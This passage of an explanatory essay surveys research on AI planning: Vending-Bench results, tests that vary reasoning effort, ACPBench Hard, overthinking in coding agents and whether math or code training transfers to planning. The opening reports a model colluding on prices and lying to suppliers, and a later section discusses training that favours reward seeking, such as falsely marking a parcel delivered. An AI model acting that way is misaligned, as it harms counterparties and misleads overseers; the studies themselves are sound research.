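Working out unstated constraints is part of planning, as it was in DeepPlanning's travel tasks, and someone who hires a manager doesn't write down that price-fixing is forbidden. Ignorance doesn't always explain the collusion, since TechRepublic reports that Opus 5 named the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, and colluded anyway. It is still fair to object that the models did what Andon Labs asked, because the prompt made money the only criterion. People also bluff in negotiations, no real supplier lost anything, and a model that suspects the suppliers are simulated may see no one to wrong.

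Misconduct isn't necessary for a high score. Andon Labs reports that GPT-6 Astra never lied, and it earned more than any of the models above that did. Opus 5's balance doesn't show how much it would have earned honestly. To find out, someone would have to run it again under rules that forbid lying and require refunds.

A simulator can also penalize bad conduct. Shi and colleagues fine the model 1,000 yuan for each expired product it sells, which makes selling them unprofitable. But designers cannot foresee every shortcut, so it is still necessary to read the emails and notes, as Andon Labs does.

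### One simulator, one laboratory

Five or six runs can distinguish GPT-6 Astra from a model that earns half as much, but can't tell apart models ranked next to each other. Halving the uncertainty takes four times as many runs. For Astra, 20 runs would cost about $16,200 in fees.

Nearly all the results come from Andon Labs, the company that designed the test. Epoch AI also lists the scores, but copies them from Andon Labs' leaderboard. In a comparison of business simulators, Shi and colleagues mark the original Vending-Bench as neither open source nor based on real commercial data, which makes it hard for others to check. Like Andon Labs, they found that models still miss a good deal of available profit, but their results can't confirm the ranking because the models and the task were different.

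The simulated people are a further weakness. In the original, GPT-4o generated each product's elasticity, reference price and base sales, and it also wrote the suppliers' emails. A model could do well by learning how another language model haggles, which may help less with an experienced human wholesaler. The paper with the sales equations has been public since February 2025, so newer models can know their form in advance, as Fable 5.2 did.

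Basing simulated customers on real sales data reduces this problem but does not remove it. Shi and colleagues built their customers from six months of sales at 99 machines and tested the simulation on eight later weeks. Total simulated sales came within 0.7% of the real figure. For a single machine in a single week, the typical error was 47%, compared with 56% for a forecast that repeats the average of the previous four weeks. However, they assumed how customers react to prices and did not test this against real behaviour, so a pricing strategy that works in the simulator might fail at a real machine. Andon Labs has started a trial with real customers and real money, *Make Me a Million-Bench*, which avoids the need to assume how buyers will react.

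## Tests that turn extended reasoning up or down

Gemini 4 Carbon earned far more than Claude Fable 5.2 in the vending simulation, but the models differ in so many ways that it's unclear how much of the gap is due to extended reasoning. To measure this, researchers keep the task the same and change how much the model reasons.

### What else changes along with the reasoning

The most direct test runs the same model with extended reasoning on and off. However, a model trained to reason before acting may have had little training in answering directly, which may partly explain GPT-5.2's score of 0.4% on DeepPlanning's travel tasks without reasoning. Some models also reason in their visible answers when extended reasoning is off, so the test understates the effect of reasoning.

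Varying the reasoning budget gives more points of comparison than turning reasoning on or off. But a higher effort setting can also change how often a model uses its tools, and a strict token limit may cut the model off before it answers.

Comparing a reasoning model with an ordinary one is the weakest way to test the effect of reasoning, because the two usually also differ in age, size and training data. Peng, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *How Foundational Skills Influence VLM-based Embodied Agents*, tested 15 models in simulated rooms, where the model sees an image and chooses how many metres to move or degrees to turn. In one task, the target is already in view and the model only has to turn until the target is centred. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 succeeded 64.2% of the time, and the older, ordinary GPT-4o 7.5%. o3's lead probably came from something other than reasoning, such as better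 training on images, because Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Opus both got worse at the task when the researchers switched thinking on.

*GSM-Agent* (2025) describes a comparison of a model's performance on the same or similar problems when it is given all the information and when it has to gather that information as an agent. This measures how much harder a problem becomes when the model has to act, not how much reasoning helps.

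### Planning split into eight questions

An overall success rate doesn't show which part of planning the reasoning improved. *ACPBench Hard* (Kokel, Katz and colleagues, 2025) breaks planning into eight kinds of question that a classical planner has to answer as it works. It translates 13 planning domains from PDDL into plain English. The table explains each kind of question using the depot at minute 20, when van 1 is at B and the road to C has just closed.

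| Subtask | What the model must do | A right answer at the depot |
|---|---|---|
| Applicability | list every action possible now | van 1 can drive to A or to E |
| Progression | list what an action makes true and false | driving to E puts van 1 at E and no longer at B |
| Validation | find the first step of a plan that can't be done | "drive from B to C" |
| Justification | remove one or two needless steps | driving to A and straight back |
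| Next action | name an action that brings the goal closer | drive to E |
| Reachability | name a fact that can never become true | A's parcel is in van 1 again |
| Action reachability | name an action that can never become possible | handing over A's parcel a second time |
| Landmarks | name a fact that every successful plan makes true | van 1 is at E, because the other way is too late |

Programs check the open-ended answers. For applicability, the list of applicable actions must be exactly right. If a model names a fact as unreachable and the checker has no stored result for it, a planner searches for a way to make that fact true. In the tests by Kokel and colleagues, o1-preview scored 89% on progression and 80% on next action, but 66% or less on the other six subtasks.

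### Two abilities

In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (July 2026), Huang, Zhang and colleagues used the same test to study what longer reasoning improves. They gave 1,040 questions, 130 of each kind, to eleven open models, the largest with 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). They tested each model in up to three conditions: answering directly, using its thinking mode, and working in OpenCode, a harness for coding agents, where it could only read and write files. In OpenCode, they told the model to keep lists of situations still to explore, situations already checked, dead ends and possible answers, and gave it 20 minutes per question.

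On 800 of the questions, Qwen3.5-27B scored 47.8% when answering directly, 62.0% with thinking and 53.6% with the scratchpad files. Reasoning helped, but the more elaborate scratchpad setup improved the score less than half as much as thinking did.

To see where the gain came from, Huang and colleagues borrowed a statistical method from educational testing, item response theory. It estimates a test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty together, from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Their best version gives each model two abilities, θ₁ and θ₂, and each question a difficulty on both, b₁ and b₂. The chance of a right answer is

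P = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Because the formula multiplies the two parts, strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in the other. Suppose a model's first ability is 2 points above a question's difficulty and its second is 2 points below. Its chance of answering correctly is then 0.88 × 0.12, or about 10.5%. Raising the first ability by another 2 points increases this only to 11.7%.

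The first ability, which the researchers call operational reasoning, matters most for applicability, progression and validation. The second, structural enumeration, matters most for reachability, action reachability and landmarks. Thinking mode raised operational reasoning by 1.81 points on average, enough to take that part of the formula from 50% to 86%, and changed structural enumeration by −0.39. The scratchpad raised operational reasoning by 1.97 and lowered structural enumeration by 1.19. Larger models were also much better at operational reasoning but hardly better at structural enumeration.

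If this pattern holds at a depot, longer reasoning would help a model work out that van 1 can drive to E and arrive at minute 30. It would be much less help in recognizing that once van 1 is back at A, no sequence of moves gets the parcel to the clinic on time.

### How firm is the second ability?

The thinking and direct conditions differ in more than thinking. The worked examples in the prompt show reasoning steps in one condition and only answers in the other, and for most models the settings that control randomness also differ. The estimated effect therefore combines the effects of all these differences. The evidence for two abilities instead of one is also modest, since the two-ability statistical model predicted 86.1% of held-out answers correctly and the one-ability model predicted 84.7%.

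With thinking, Qwen3.5-27B got 6.9% of the action reachability questions right. Nearly every model fails this task, so it can't show much improvement. Accuracy rose only to 10.0% when Huang and colleagues supplied the complete list of reachable actions, so working out what is reachable can't have been the only obstacle.

The same experiment gave a clearer result for reachable facts. The model got 55.4% right with no list and 70.0% with the full list. Accuracy fell to 36.9% when the list covered only roughly the nearer half of the reachable facts, probably because the model assumed that anything missing from the list was impossible. When the model wrote a program to produce the list, it scored 35.4%, mostly because the programs described the wrong problem.

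Producing an answer is also harder than judging one. With thinking, the models averaged 76.9% accuracy on yes-or-no questions about reachability and 28.5% when they had to name an unreachable fact. Guessing alone would get half of the yes-or-no questions right, but the gap is too wide for guessing to explain all of it.

The second ability can also improve without outside help in listing what is reachable. When Qwen3.5-27B repeatedly analysed its failures and tried again, its landmark score rose from 53.8% to 65.4%, and both of its estimated abilities went up. Some of that gain may come just from having another try. The finding that reasoning hardly improves the second ability therefore applies to ordinary thinking mode in models of modest size. Huang and colleagues did not test frontier models such as GPT-5.5, and they say stronger models may behave differently.

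### Rooms and video games

The questions in ACPBench Hard are about planning, but the model doesn't have to act. Peng and colleagues had models act in a simulated room and found that turning thinking on helped some skills and hurt others. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Opus got better at describing what they saw and at planning, which was tested by having them put an object in a given place, with ready-made functions for moving around. They got worse at aiming and at walking up to an object they could already see. The simulated room waits for each move, so delay can't explain the decline. The researchers suggest that long reasoning complicates simple movements.

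*Game-TARS* (2025), from ByteDance, compares no thinking, thinking at every step, and thinking only at some steps. ByteDance trained its game-playing model partly on recordings of people thinking aloud at least three times a minute as they played. The recorded actions were 50 to 100 milliseconds apart, far too close together for a thought before each one. In the table, higher is better except for race time and tokens.

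| Thinking | Minecraft, tasks completed | Doom, score | Race, time to checkpoint | 2048, score | Tokens per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 13.2 | 12.4 s | 445 | 22 |
| At every step | 45% | 7.2 | 11.3 s | 986 | 68 |
| At some steps | 63% | 11.5 | 9.3 s | 924 | 37 |

Thinking at every step more than doubled the score in 2048, a puzzle in which each slide of the tiles limits the next. In Doom, a fast shooting game, it cut the score by almost half. The researchers attribute the drop to delay and to mistaken reasoning, in which the model decided that it had already reached a goal and stopped acting, but the experiment doesn't separate the two causes. ByteDance paused its browser games, including Race, while the model computed, so the better race times with thinking don't reflect any delay it would cause in real time. Even constant thinking took only 68 tokens a step, so the experiment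 is weak evidence about models that write thousands.

In the depot example, the best reasoning time depends on how much it delays the vans. Suppose a model picks the right detour 60% of the time after half a minute of reasoning, 90% after three minutes and 97% after six. Before the vans leave, six minutes is best. If van 1 is waiting at B with five minutes to spare, three minutes is best. If the road through E also gets a minute slower for every minute van 1 waits, three minutes of reasoning delays the van by six minutes, so the model should decide after half a minute.

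### Simulating instead of looking

A model can also reason instead of gathering information. In *Exploring the Necessity of Reasoning in LLM-based Agent Scenarios*, Zhou, Tie and colleagues (2025) compared three ordinary models with five reasoning models on nine kinds of task, most with 55 items. The table gives some of their results, in percent.

| Model | Type | Writing a plan | Replanning | Calling a tool correctly | Household tasks |
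|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | ordinary | 20.0 | 34.5 | 89.2 | 89.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | ordinary | 60.0 | 50.9 | 82.9 | 94.5 |
| DeepSeek R1 | reasoning | 93.6 | 81.8 | 16.2 | 83.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | reasoning | 90.9 | 63.6 | 86.5 | 89.1 |

The reasoning models did far better on the planning questions, which come from PlanBench. According to Zhou and colleagues, R1 did badly at tool calls because it tended to make up a tool's output when it didn't have the real one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet didn't have this problem, so reasoning doesn't necessarily cause it. The differences on household tasks are small, given that one item is worth 1.8 points.

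They also removed the short thought that the harness normally requires before each action. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score then rose from 70.9% to 87.3% on web shopping but fell from 94.5% to 83.6% on household tasks, which require keeping track of subgoals. The test is weaker for R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet because it apparently left their built-in reasoning on.

Cuadron, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Danger of Overthinking*, studied programming agents' habit of simulating results. They define overthinking as relying on internal reasoning when the agent should have looked for outside information, and they describe three patterns. An agent may keep planning without making progress. It may issue a chain of actions without waiting for the result of the first, as if a dispatcher ordered van 1 to E, to C and back to the depot in one message and never read the reply from E. Or it may stop because it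 has predicted the outcome.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet read about 4,000 records of agents trying to fix real software bugs and scored each from 0 to 10 for overthinking, without seeing whether the fix had worked. Reasoning models averaged 3.5 and ordinary models 2.2, and models with higher scores fixed fewer bugs. This doesn't prove that overthinking caused the failures, since an agent that is already stuck may start to repeat the same plans.

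The results show that overthinking is different from thinking for a long time. At high reasoning effort, o1 fixed 29.1% of the faults, scored 2.43 for overthinking and cost $1,400. At low effort, it fixed 21.0%, scored 2.77 and cost $400. Changing the harness so that o1 could use its built-in format for tool calls instead of plain text made a bigger difference. At high effort, o1 then fixed 47.7% of the faults, and its overthinking score fell to 1.05. DeepSeek R1 scored about the same as DeepSeek-V3, the ordinary model it was built on, and that pair is better matched than most.

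Cuadron and colleagues ran o1 twice at low effort and kept the attempt with the lower overthinking score. This fixed 27.3% of the faults for $800, nearly as many as one run at high effort. Choosing from three attempts fixed 30.3%.

### Mistakes and drafts that stay in the text

What a model writes usually stays in its context, where a wrong conclusion can mislead it later. Huang and colleagues give an example from an earlier run of the scratchpad. The model had to name an action that could never become possible in a world of trucks, parcels and one plane. One correct answer was to unload a parcel from the plane at a place without an airport. Instead, the model named a flight that the plane could have made immediately. It had guessed which places were airports from the plane's location. It wrote a reminder to check for other airports but never did.

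Old reasoning may also crowd out new observations. Cuadron and colleagues argue that accumulated reasoning can distort how a model interprets feedback from the environment, but their direct evidence is thin. They report no link between the size of a model's context window and its overthinking score, but their example compares two models with windows of the same size. In the ARC-AGI-3 results, by contrast, GPT-5.6 Sol played much better when the harness kept its reasoning.

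Cheng, Huang and colleagues (*When Should Agents Think?*, October 2026) measured how long a piece of reasoning stays useful. They took successful runs by Qwen3.5-9B on science tasks and web shopping, kept the reasoning up to a given turn, deleted the rest, and had the model choose each later action again four times. Some reasoning supported only the next action, while some still led to the right action several turns later. A harness that discards all old reasoning therefore loses useful plans, and one that asks for new reasoning at every turn produces a lot of repetition.

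### When more reasoning pays

More reasoning helps when the model already has the facts it needs, early choices limit later ones, and a delay does little harm. Writing a Blocksworld plan, fitting together a travel itinerary and playing 2048 all meet these conditions. More reasoning helps much less in fast games and when the model is turning towards a visible object. When a fact is missing, the model should look it up, and reasoning is useful mainly for deciding what to look up.

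Most long tasks include some turns that need reasoning and some that don't, so Cheng and colleagues trained a model to tell them apart. They removed the reasoning from each successful run one turn at a time, and counted it as unnecessary if the recorded actions stayed about as probable without it. Qwen3.5-9B was trained on the shortened runs, and then with reinforcement learning that rewarded success and taught it to skip reasoning at such turns. The table compares it with the same model after ordinary versions of both training stages. Token counts show the average amount of reasoning per run.

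| Task | Success, ordinary training | Success, trained to skip | Tokens, ordinary | Tokens, trained to skip | Turns without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science experiments | 74.6% | 73.3% | 2,073 | 1,403 | 70% |
| Web shopping | 52.0% | 53.4% | 2,702 | 535 | 56% |
| Using apps | 65.3% | 65.1% | 3,545 | 1,900 | 52% |
| Answering questions by search | 35.8% | 35.0% | 2,163 | 822 | 6% |

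Success hardly changed, though the model wrote between a third and four fifths less. In the science tasks and the apps, it reasoned at fewer turns but wrote more each time. In the search task, it still reasoned at nearly every turn but more briefly, which makes sense if it has to read each search result before writing the next query.

Cutting reasoning too far lowers success. Another version of the model used only 124 tokens per shopping run, and its success rate fell to 46.0%. In the science tasks, the same version used 609 tokens and still succeeded 73.0% of the time, so the right amount of reasoning depends on the task.

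Strong models differ greatly in how much they write. On the app tasks, GPT-5.5 at medium effort succeeded 91.1% of the time with about 1,000 reasoning tokens per run, while GLM-5.3 succeeded 77.6% of the time with about 17,000. Because this also compares different models, it doesn't show that GLM-5.3 would do better if it wrote less.

Another way to limit reasoning is to let an ordinary model act and have a reasoning model review its failures, as Zhou and colleagues recommend. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet as reviewer, Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly worked out the effects of a plan 98.2% of the time, up from 89.1% when it reviewed its own failures. But R1 also reached 98.2% when it did both the acting and the reviewing, and it did better than any of the mixed pairs at writing plans and at replanning, so the reason to mix models is to lower cost rather than to improve accuracy.

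The method of Cheng and colleagues has limits that would matter to a dispatcher. It learns which turns need no reasoning from runs that ended well, and such runs may contain few disruptions as serious as a closed road. The four tasks also pause while the model reasons, so training did not teach it to reason for less time when a van is standing still.

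## Whether training on mathematics and code transfers to planning

The models that lead in trip planning, unfamiliar games and simulated trade are also among the best at mathematics and programming. This doesn't show that training on mathematics made them better planners, because laboratories don't publish the mix of tasks they train on. Xie, Gao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Logic-RL* that DeepSeek released R1's parameters but not its training code or data. If a laboratory has trained a model in hundreds of simulated shops, a high balance in Vending-Bench 2 may come entirely from that practice.

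A cleaner test measures how well a single model plans before and after training only on mathematics or code. Any improvement must come from the training, though it may be shallow. For example, the model may only have learned to put its answer where the marking program looks for it.

### From mathematics and code to planning

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025), Huan, Li and colleagues ran this test on Qwen3-14B-Base, an open model from Alibaba trained to predict text but not yet trained to reason. They measured planning with ACPBench, which has yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions about the same kinds of domain as ACPBench Hard. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), Cheng, Huang and colleagues (a different team from the one that trained models to skip reasoning) repeated the test with the same starting model and added Google's Gemma-3-12B. In the table,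 "imitation" means training a model to copy worked solutions from a stronger one, and scores are percentages.

| Study | Starting model | Training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huan and colleagues | Qwen3-14B | mathematics, reinforcement learning | 10.7 | 65.4 |
| Huan and colleagues | Qwen3-14B | mathematics, imitation | 10.7 | 68.6 |
| Cheng and colleagues | Qwen3-14B | mathematics, reinforcement learning | 54.3 | 66.1 |
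| Cheng and colleagues | Qwen3-14B | mathematics and code, reinforcement learning | 54.3 | 72.1 |
| Cheng and colleagues | Qwen3-14B | mathematics, imitation | 54.3 | 61.8 |
| Cheng and colleagues | Gemma-3-12B | mathematics, reinforcement learning | 69.3 | 65.0 |
| Cheng and colleagues | Gemma-3-12B | mathematics, imitation | 69.3 | 49.6 |

Most of the 55-point gain in the first two rows may come from the model learning to give answers in a form the marking program can read, not from transfer. Guessing gets half of yes-or-no questions right, so a model that starts at 10.7% is probably giving answers the program can't read. The same model scored 54.3% in the later study.

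The low starting score also distorts Huan and colleagues' index of transfer, which is a model's average relative gain on other tasks divided by its average relative gain in mathematics. For the model they trained with reinforcement learning, ACPBench accounts for about 87% of the gain on the four reasoning tests outside mathematics.

The later study is more believable, and its result is mixed. Training on mathematics alone raised Qwen's planning score by about 12 points, and training on mathematics plus 5,000 coding problems raised it by about 18. The same mathematics problems lowered Gemma's planning score by four points. On a test of tool use, mathematics training had the opposite effects, lowering Qwen's score from 30.9% to 22.7% and raising Gemma's from 43.3% to 52.6%. Interactive planning requires both planning and tool use, and neither model improved at both.

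Cheng and colleagues also tested whether the models could write plans, using BoxNet, a puzzle in which a central planner directs agents on a grid to move coloured boxes to matching targets. It comes from *REASONING GYM* (2025), a collection of puzzle generators with automatic checkers. Qwen solved 3.8% of the puzzles in one attempt before training, 9.9% after training on mathematics, and 11.2% after training on mathematics and code. Given 1,024 attempts, it solved 34%, 51% and 67% at least once at the same three stages. The training did transfer to planning, but from a very low base, and the model still failed almost nine times in ten on a single attempt. The results over 1,024 attempts are less relevant to work such as dispatching, where a planner can't try that many plans on the road.

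### Why the same practice can help or hurt

Cheng and colleagues collected 16 answers to each of 240 questions from Qwen before and after mathematics training, and grouped the answers by strategy. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. About 13% of the answers after training used a strategy that didn't appear among the model's earlier answers to that question. Training had mostly changed how often the model used each of its existing strategies.

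They built a mathematical model of this process, in which the network first picks a strategy and then carries it out. With one training problem, the share of answers that use strategy z on a new problem becomes

new share ∝ old share × (share in training after / share in training before)^c

where c measures how similar the new problem looks to the network.

Suppose a model calculates on half of all dispatch questions and first asks for a missing fact on the other half, and does the same on mathematics problems. Training on mathematics raises the share of mathematics problems on which it calculates from 50% to 95%. If c is 0.5, the shares on dispatch questions become proportional to 0.5 × 1.9^0.5, or 0.69, for calculating and 0.5 × 0.1^0.5, or 0.16, for asking, so the model now asks for the missing fact only 19% of the time. Although its training included no dispatch questions, it has become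 better at those that require adding up minutes and worse at those that depend on whether the road to E is open.

The account fits the opposite results for Qwen and Gemma, since the two models start with different tendencies. But it assumes a fixed list of strategies, and it attributes most changes on new tasks to the choice of strategy, when some of the gain could come from carrying out the same strategy with fewer errors.

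### From puzzles and games to mathematics

If reinforcement learning teaches a general reasoning skill, that skill should also transfer from puzzles to mathematics. Xie and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on fewer than 5,000 puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. In one puzzle, Zoey claims that Oliver is not a knight, and Oliver claims that he is a knight if and only if Zoey is a knave. The only consistent answer is that Zoey is a knave and Oliver is a knight.

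The model's average score on the puzzles rose from 19% to 89%. Its score rose by 125% on the AIME and by 38% on the AMC, an easier competition. These two gains are relative, so a rise from 4% to 9% of problems would count as 125%.

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) had models play noughts and crosses, a simple form of poker and a negotiation game against themselves. These games give an exact reward without human markers, because one player wins and the other loses, and a copy of the model is always an evenly matched opponent. The average score of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model over eight mathematics and science tests rose from 34.0% to 44.5%. Training the same model to copy 25,000 expert games raised its score only to 39.7%. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had already been trained to follow instructions, gained just 2.0 points, so part of Qwen's gain may again come from practice in answering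 test questions.

A single-attempt score doesn't show whether a model has learned to solve new problems or has become more consistent at problems it could already solve sometimes. In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026) therefore counted how many very hard mathematics problems a model solved at least once in 32 attempts. They started with a 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3, a fully documented open model, that had not been trained with reinforcement learning, and they trained it only on grid-based logic puzzles.

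| Stage | Hard problems solved at least once in 32 attempts |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 16% |
| After copying worked puzzle solutions | 23% |
| After ordinary reinforcement learning on puzzles | 29% |
| After reinforcement learning with a bonus for unusual correct solutions | 36% |

Ordinary reinforcement learning made the model more persistent and less flexible. On the mathematics problems, its longest unbroken run of calculating and checking roughly doubled on average, from 3.2 to 6.6 passages. Tentative guesses fell from 2.0 to 0.6 per solution, and abandoned lines of reasoning from 0.41 to 0.08. The bonus restored much of the lost flexibility. Following one line of reasoning to the end works well when the problem doesn't change, but at minute 20 the dispatcher has to drop a plan that was correct ten minutes earlier.

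In *GlyphBench*, Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026) gave three copies of Qwen3.5-4B the same amount of training, one on 100 games, one on 100 mathematics problems and one on 100 coding problems. They then tested the models on 3,100 new puzzles from *REASONING GYM*. The untrained model got 56.0% right. Code training raised this to 59.0%, mathematics to 62.3% and games to 63.5%. The lead of games over mathematics is small but statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.4 to 2.0 points. However, 100 mathematics problems is a small training set. On separate tests of competition mathematics and software repair, the changes were inconclusive.

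The experiment used interactive games for training and non-interactive puzzles for testing, so it measures transfer from interactive planning. On transfer to interactive planning, Creus Castanyer and colleagues cite an earlier study, lmgame-Bench, which found that training on Sokoban or Tetris improved a model's results on other games, planning problems and a simulated web shop. This is closer to the question, but Sokoban is itself a planning puzzle, so the result doesn't show that training on mathematics would have the same effect.

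### Training on many tasks at once

Training on a single subject narrows a model's habits, so the obvious remedy is to mix subjects. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) supports this on a small scale, reporting that an 8-billion-parameter model became better at mathematics when its 20,000 coding problems were spread over four kinds of task instead of one.

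Training on a wider mix of tasks proved difficult. In *R1-Code-Interpreter*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 144 reasoning and planning tasks, including Blocksworld, and trained Qwen models on 107 of them. The models could write and run programs while they reasoned. Reinforcement learning raised the average score by 27.4% with a single training task, but by only 3.3% with all 107.

Chen and colleagues trace part of the problem to how the method scores attempts against one another. If a model solves a problem with probability p and makes G attempts at it, their upper bound on the squared size of the training update contains the factor

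p(1 − p)(1 − 1/G)

The expected variance in outcomes across five attempts is 0.20 when the model succeeds half the time, 0.038 when it succeeds one time in twenty, and zero when it always fails. Many problems in a broad mix are far too hard or far too easy for the model and contribute almost nothing to training. Estimating which problems the model could learn most from, and starting with those, raised the gain from reinforcement learning to 9.3% on average.

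Their largest model went from 44.1% to 72.4% on the 37 tasks it had not trained on, slightly above GPT-4o with the same ability to run code. Most of that rise came from copying GPT-4o's worked examples, not from reinforcement learning. The unseen tasks come from the same three collections as the training tasks. A model that solves Blocksworld by writing a search program is again the borderline case in which code does the searching.

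### Practising in many environments

Several 2026 studies train agents in environments that respond to their actions, then test them in unfamiliar ones. *Agent-World* (2026) reports that as the number of simulated software environments used in training increased from 0 to 1,978, the average score on four tests of tool use rose from 18.4% to 38.5%. About half of that gain came from a web-search test. Scores also improved steadily on a test in which the model acts as an airline's customer-service agent, which is about as close to operational work as these tests get. The gains were largest up to 500 environments and shrank after that. *EnvFactory* (2026) reports the same flattening between 50 and 85 environments.

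Training in only a few environments can make agents worse in others. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) finds that reinforcement learning in one environment raises an agent's score there but often lowers it in others. Training on Sokoban or a text world of science experiments lowered scores elsewhere the least. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) claims more broadly that the performance of agents trained in a few fixed environments often collapses when the rules change.

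The environments don't have to be realistic. In *PhantomEnvironments* (2026), agents learned to search by answering questions about invented worlds, whose articles a program had written from templates. They then did well on real search tests, and on the newer ones often beat agents trained on real data. The number of facts an agent had to chain together to reach an answer mattered more than any other kind of complexity. The agents had learned a procedure of looking something up, using the result to decide what to look up next, and searching for longer when the question was harder.

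Direct training, as opposed to transfer, can also teach interactive planning from scratch. In *Expanding the Action Space of LLMs to Reason Beyond Language*, Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave a model a list of hidden numbers that it could only compare or swap two at a time. Four items have 24 possible orders, so any method needs at least five comparisons in the worst case. The model learned to sort four items perfectly and found an efficient procedure that nobody had shown it. This is evidence that reinforcement learning can teach a language model to act to gather information when the reward is exact and practice is easy to generate.

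### When rewarding results produces thinking

It is not obvious why training that rewards only results should produce reasoning, since writing text does not change the environment. *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (Hanna and Corrado, 2025) addresses this question by extending the Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of decision-making under uncertainty. Like the textbook's planning domain, an MDP has states and actions, but its outcomes are random and it has rewards instead of a goal. The paper's "thought MDP" adds thought states and thought actions. A thought action changes only the thought state and earns no reward, but it uses up a step, and each step multiplies later rewards by a discount γ below 1.

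The best possible policy in a thought MDP never thinks, because it could save a step by doing at once whatever it would have decided on afterwards. A model in training isn't that good yet. Hanna and Corrado prove that training will switch a model from acting to thinking only if it already does better from the thought state it reaches. In symbols, the condition is

γ · v(s, τ′) > q(s, a) for every action a

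where v(s, τ′) is the reward the model can expect after the thought, and q(s, a) is what it can expect if it takes action a immediately.

Suppose van 1 is at B, γ = 0.9, and the model picks the right detour 50% of the time when it answers at once and 80% of the time after it has started writing out arrival times. Thinking first is then worth 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, compared with 0.5 for answering at once, so training will favour writing out the times. If the model's written arithmetic is no better than its guess, thinking is worth only 0.45 and training will discourage it. If practice later raises the accuracy of the immediate answer to 75%, which exceeds 0.72, the thinking will fade. In Hanna and Corrado's ten-state example, thinking fades first near the goal and then everywhere.

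On this account, reinforcement learning brings out methods that the model already has. Models have read far more worked mathematics than dispatchers' reasoning, so reinforcement learning may have less to bring out at a depot. Hanna and Corrado also assume that the world does not change while the model thinks, which they say is a problem for settings such as driving.

The same limit applies to useful actions. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) describes games in which a familiar tool, a key, usually works, but the evidence sometimes favours switching to a hammer. When the models tried the switch often enough, training moved them towards the better choice and closed 74–95% of the gap in reward to the optimal policy. When they almost never tried the hammer, training cut their already small probability of choosing it by a quarter to a half. A model that rarely phones the road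 authority may phone even less after training, because on most days the road is open and the van gets through without the call.

### What varied training selects for

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, December 2026) presents a framework that splits the change in how common a trait is during training into the separate training pressures that cause it. The framework predicts that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments.

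*Physics of RL*, a forum post, compares a trait in training to a variant spreading through a population. In the simplest version, every training step in which the trait brings extra reward adds a fixed amount to its log-odds. As a toy example, suppose that amount is 0.01 and a trait starts in 1% of attempts. A trick that works in only one of ten environments is rewarded in 100 of 1,000 training steps and ends up in about 3% of attempts. Checking a fact before relying on it helps in all ten environments, so it is rewarded in all 1,000 steps and ends up in more than 99% of attempts. The trick would spread just as far if all 1,000 steps took place in the environment where it works.

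This is encouraging for planning, since checking facts, keeping notes and revising a plan are useful almost everywhere. Working out what the marking program rewards is also useful almost everywhere, and van der Weij and co-authors give seeking reward as an example of a strategy that varied training may favour. At a depot, a model with that habit might mark the clinic's parcel as delivered while it is still in the van.

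The evidence on how often this happens is mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that versions of an OpenAI model sided more with their grader as reinforcement learning went on. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate the result on Olmo 3, whose developers publish versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and didn't find the same effect.

### Why dispatch is hard to practise

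Direct tests of transfer from mathematics or code to operational planning appear to be missing. None of these experiments measures how well a model dispatches vans, controls stock or draws up rosters before and after training on mathematics. The nearest results concern a box-moving puzzle, tool use and questions about planning, and the evidence for transfer differs between models.

Transfer would matter less if models could train on the operational work itself, but real operations give rewards too slowly. R1-Zero's training took about 5.3 million attempts. If one day at one depot counts as an attempt, a thousand depots working 260 days a year would need about 20 years to supply that many. The method also compares 16 attempts at the same problem, and a depot can't repeat the same day 16 times.

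People may also disagree about the reward. Suppose van 1 reaches the clinic at minute 52 and the receptionist has waited. The clinic is content, but the parcel is late under the contract and the driver has missed a break. Training requires a single number for that day, and whoever picks it decides which goals the model will learn to sacrifice. The reward is also noisy, because a bad decision can still end well if the road reopens.

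A simulator solves the problem of speed, but training in one is expensive. One simulated year of Vending-Bench 2 cost $104 in model fees for GPT-6 Sol, so a single training step with 512 runs, as in R1-Zero's training, would cost about $53,000 at those rates. A laboratory pays less than list price for its own model, but it would get only one reward from each run of thousands of messages.

*PhantomEnvironments* suggests a way to train planning with fewer resources. A program could generate thousands of invented towns with random road closures and compute every arrival time exactly, and a model might learn from them to check a road before sending a van down it. *State2State* (2026) removes the need to write tasks by hand by exploring an environment and turning the situations it reaches into goals, such as having van 1 at E at minute 30 with the clinic's parcel on board. So far, this method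 has improved models of 4 and 8 billion parameters, with promising results in environments they hadn't trained in.

Neither method determines how other people will behave, so someone still has to decide how many drivers will divert through E, or how long a receptionist will wait if asked politely. Shi and colleagues based their simulated customers on real sales, but even these were poor predictors of a single machine's results over a week. A model trained with unrealistic simulated people will learn to plan for them rather than real ones.

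## Language models combined with planning software

A developer who can't train a model on dispatch can still connect it to software that plans well. Classical planners and constraint solvers search quickly and don't return plans that break the rules, but they need an exact description of the problem, which few dispatchers could write. Language models can read ordinary requests but make mistakes in long plans. There are four main ways to combine language models with planning software.

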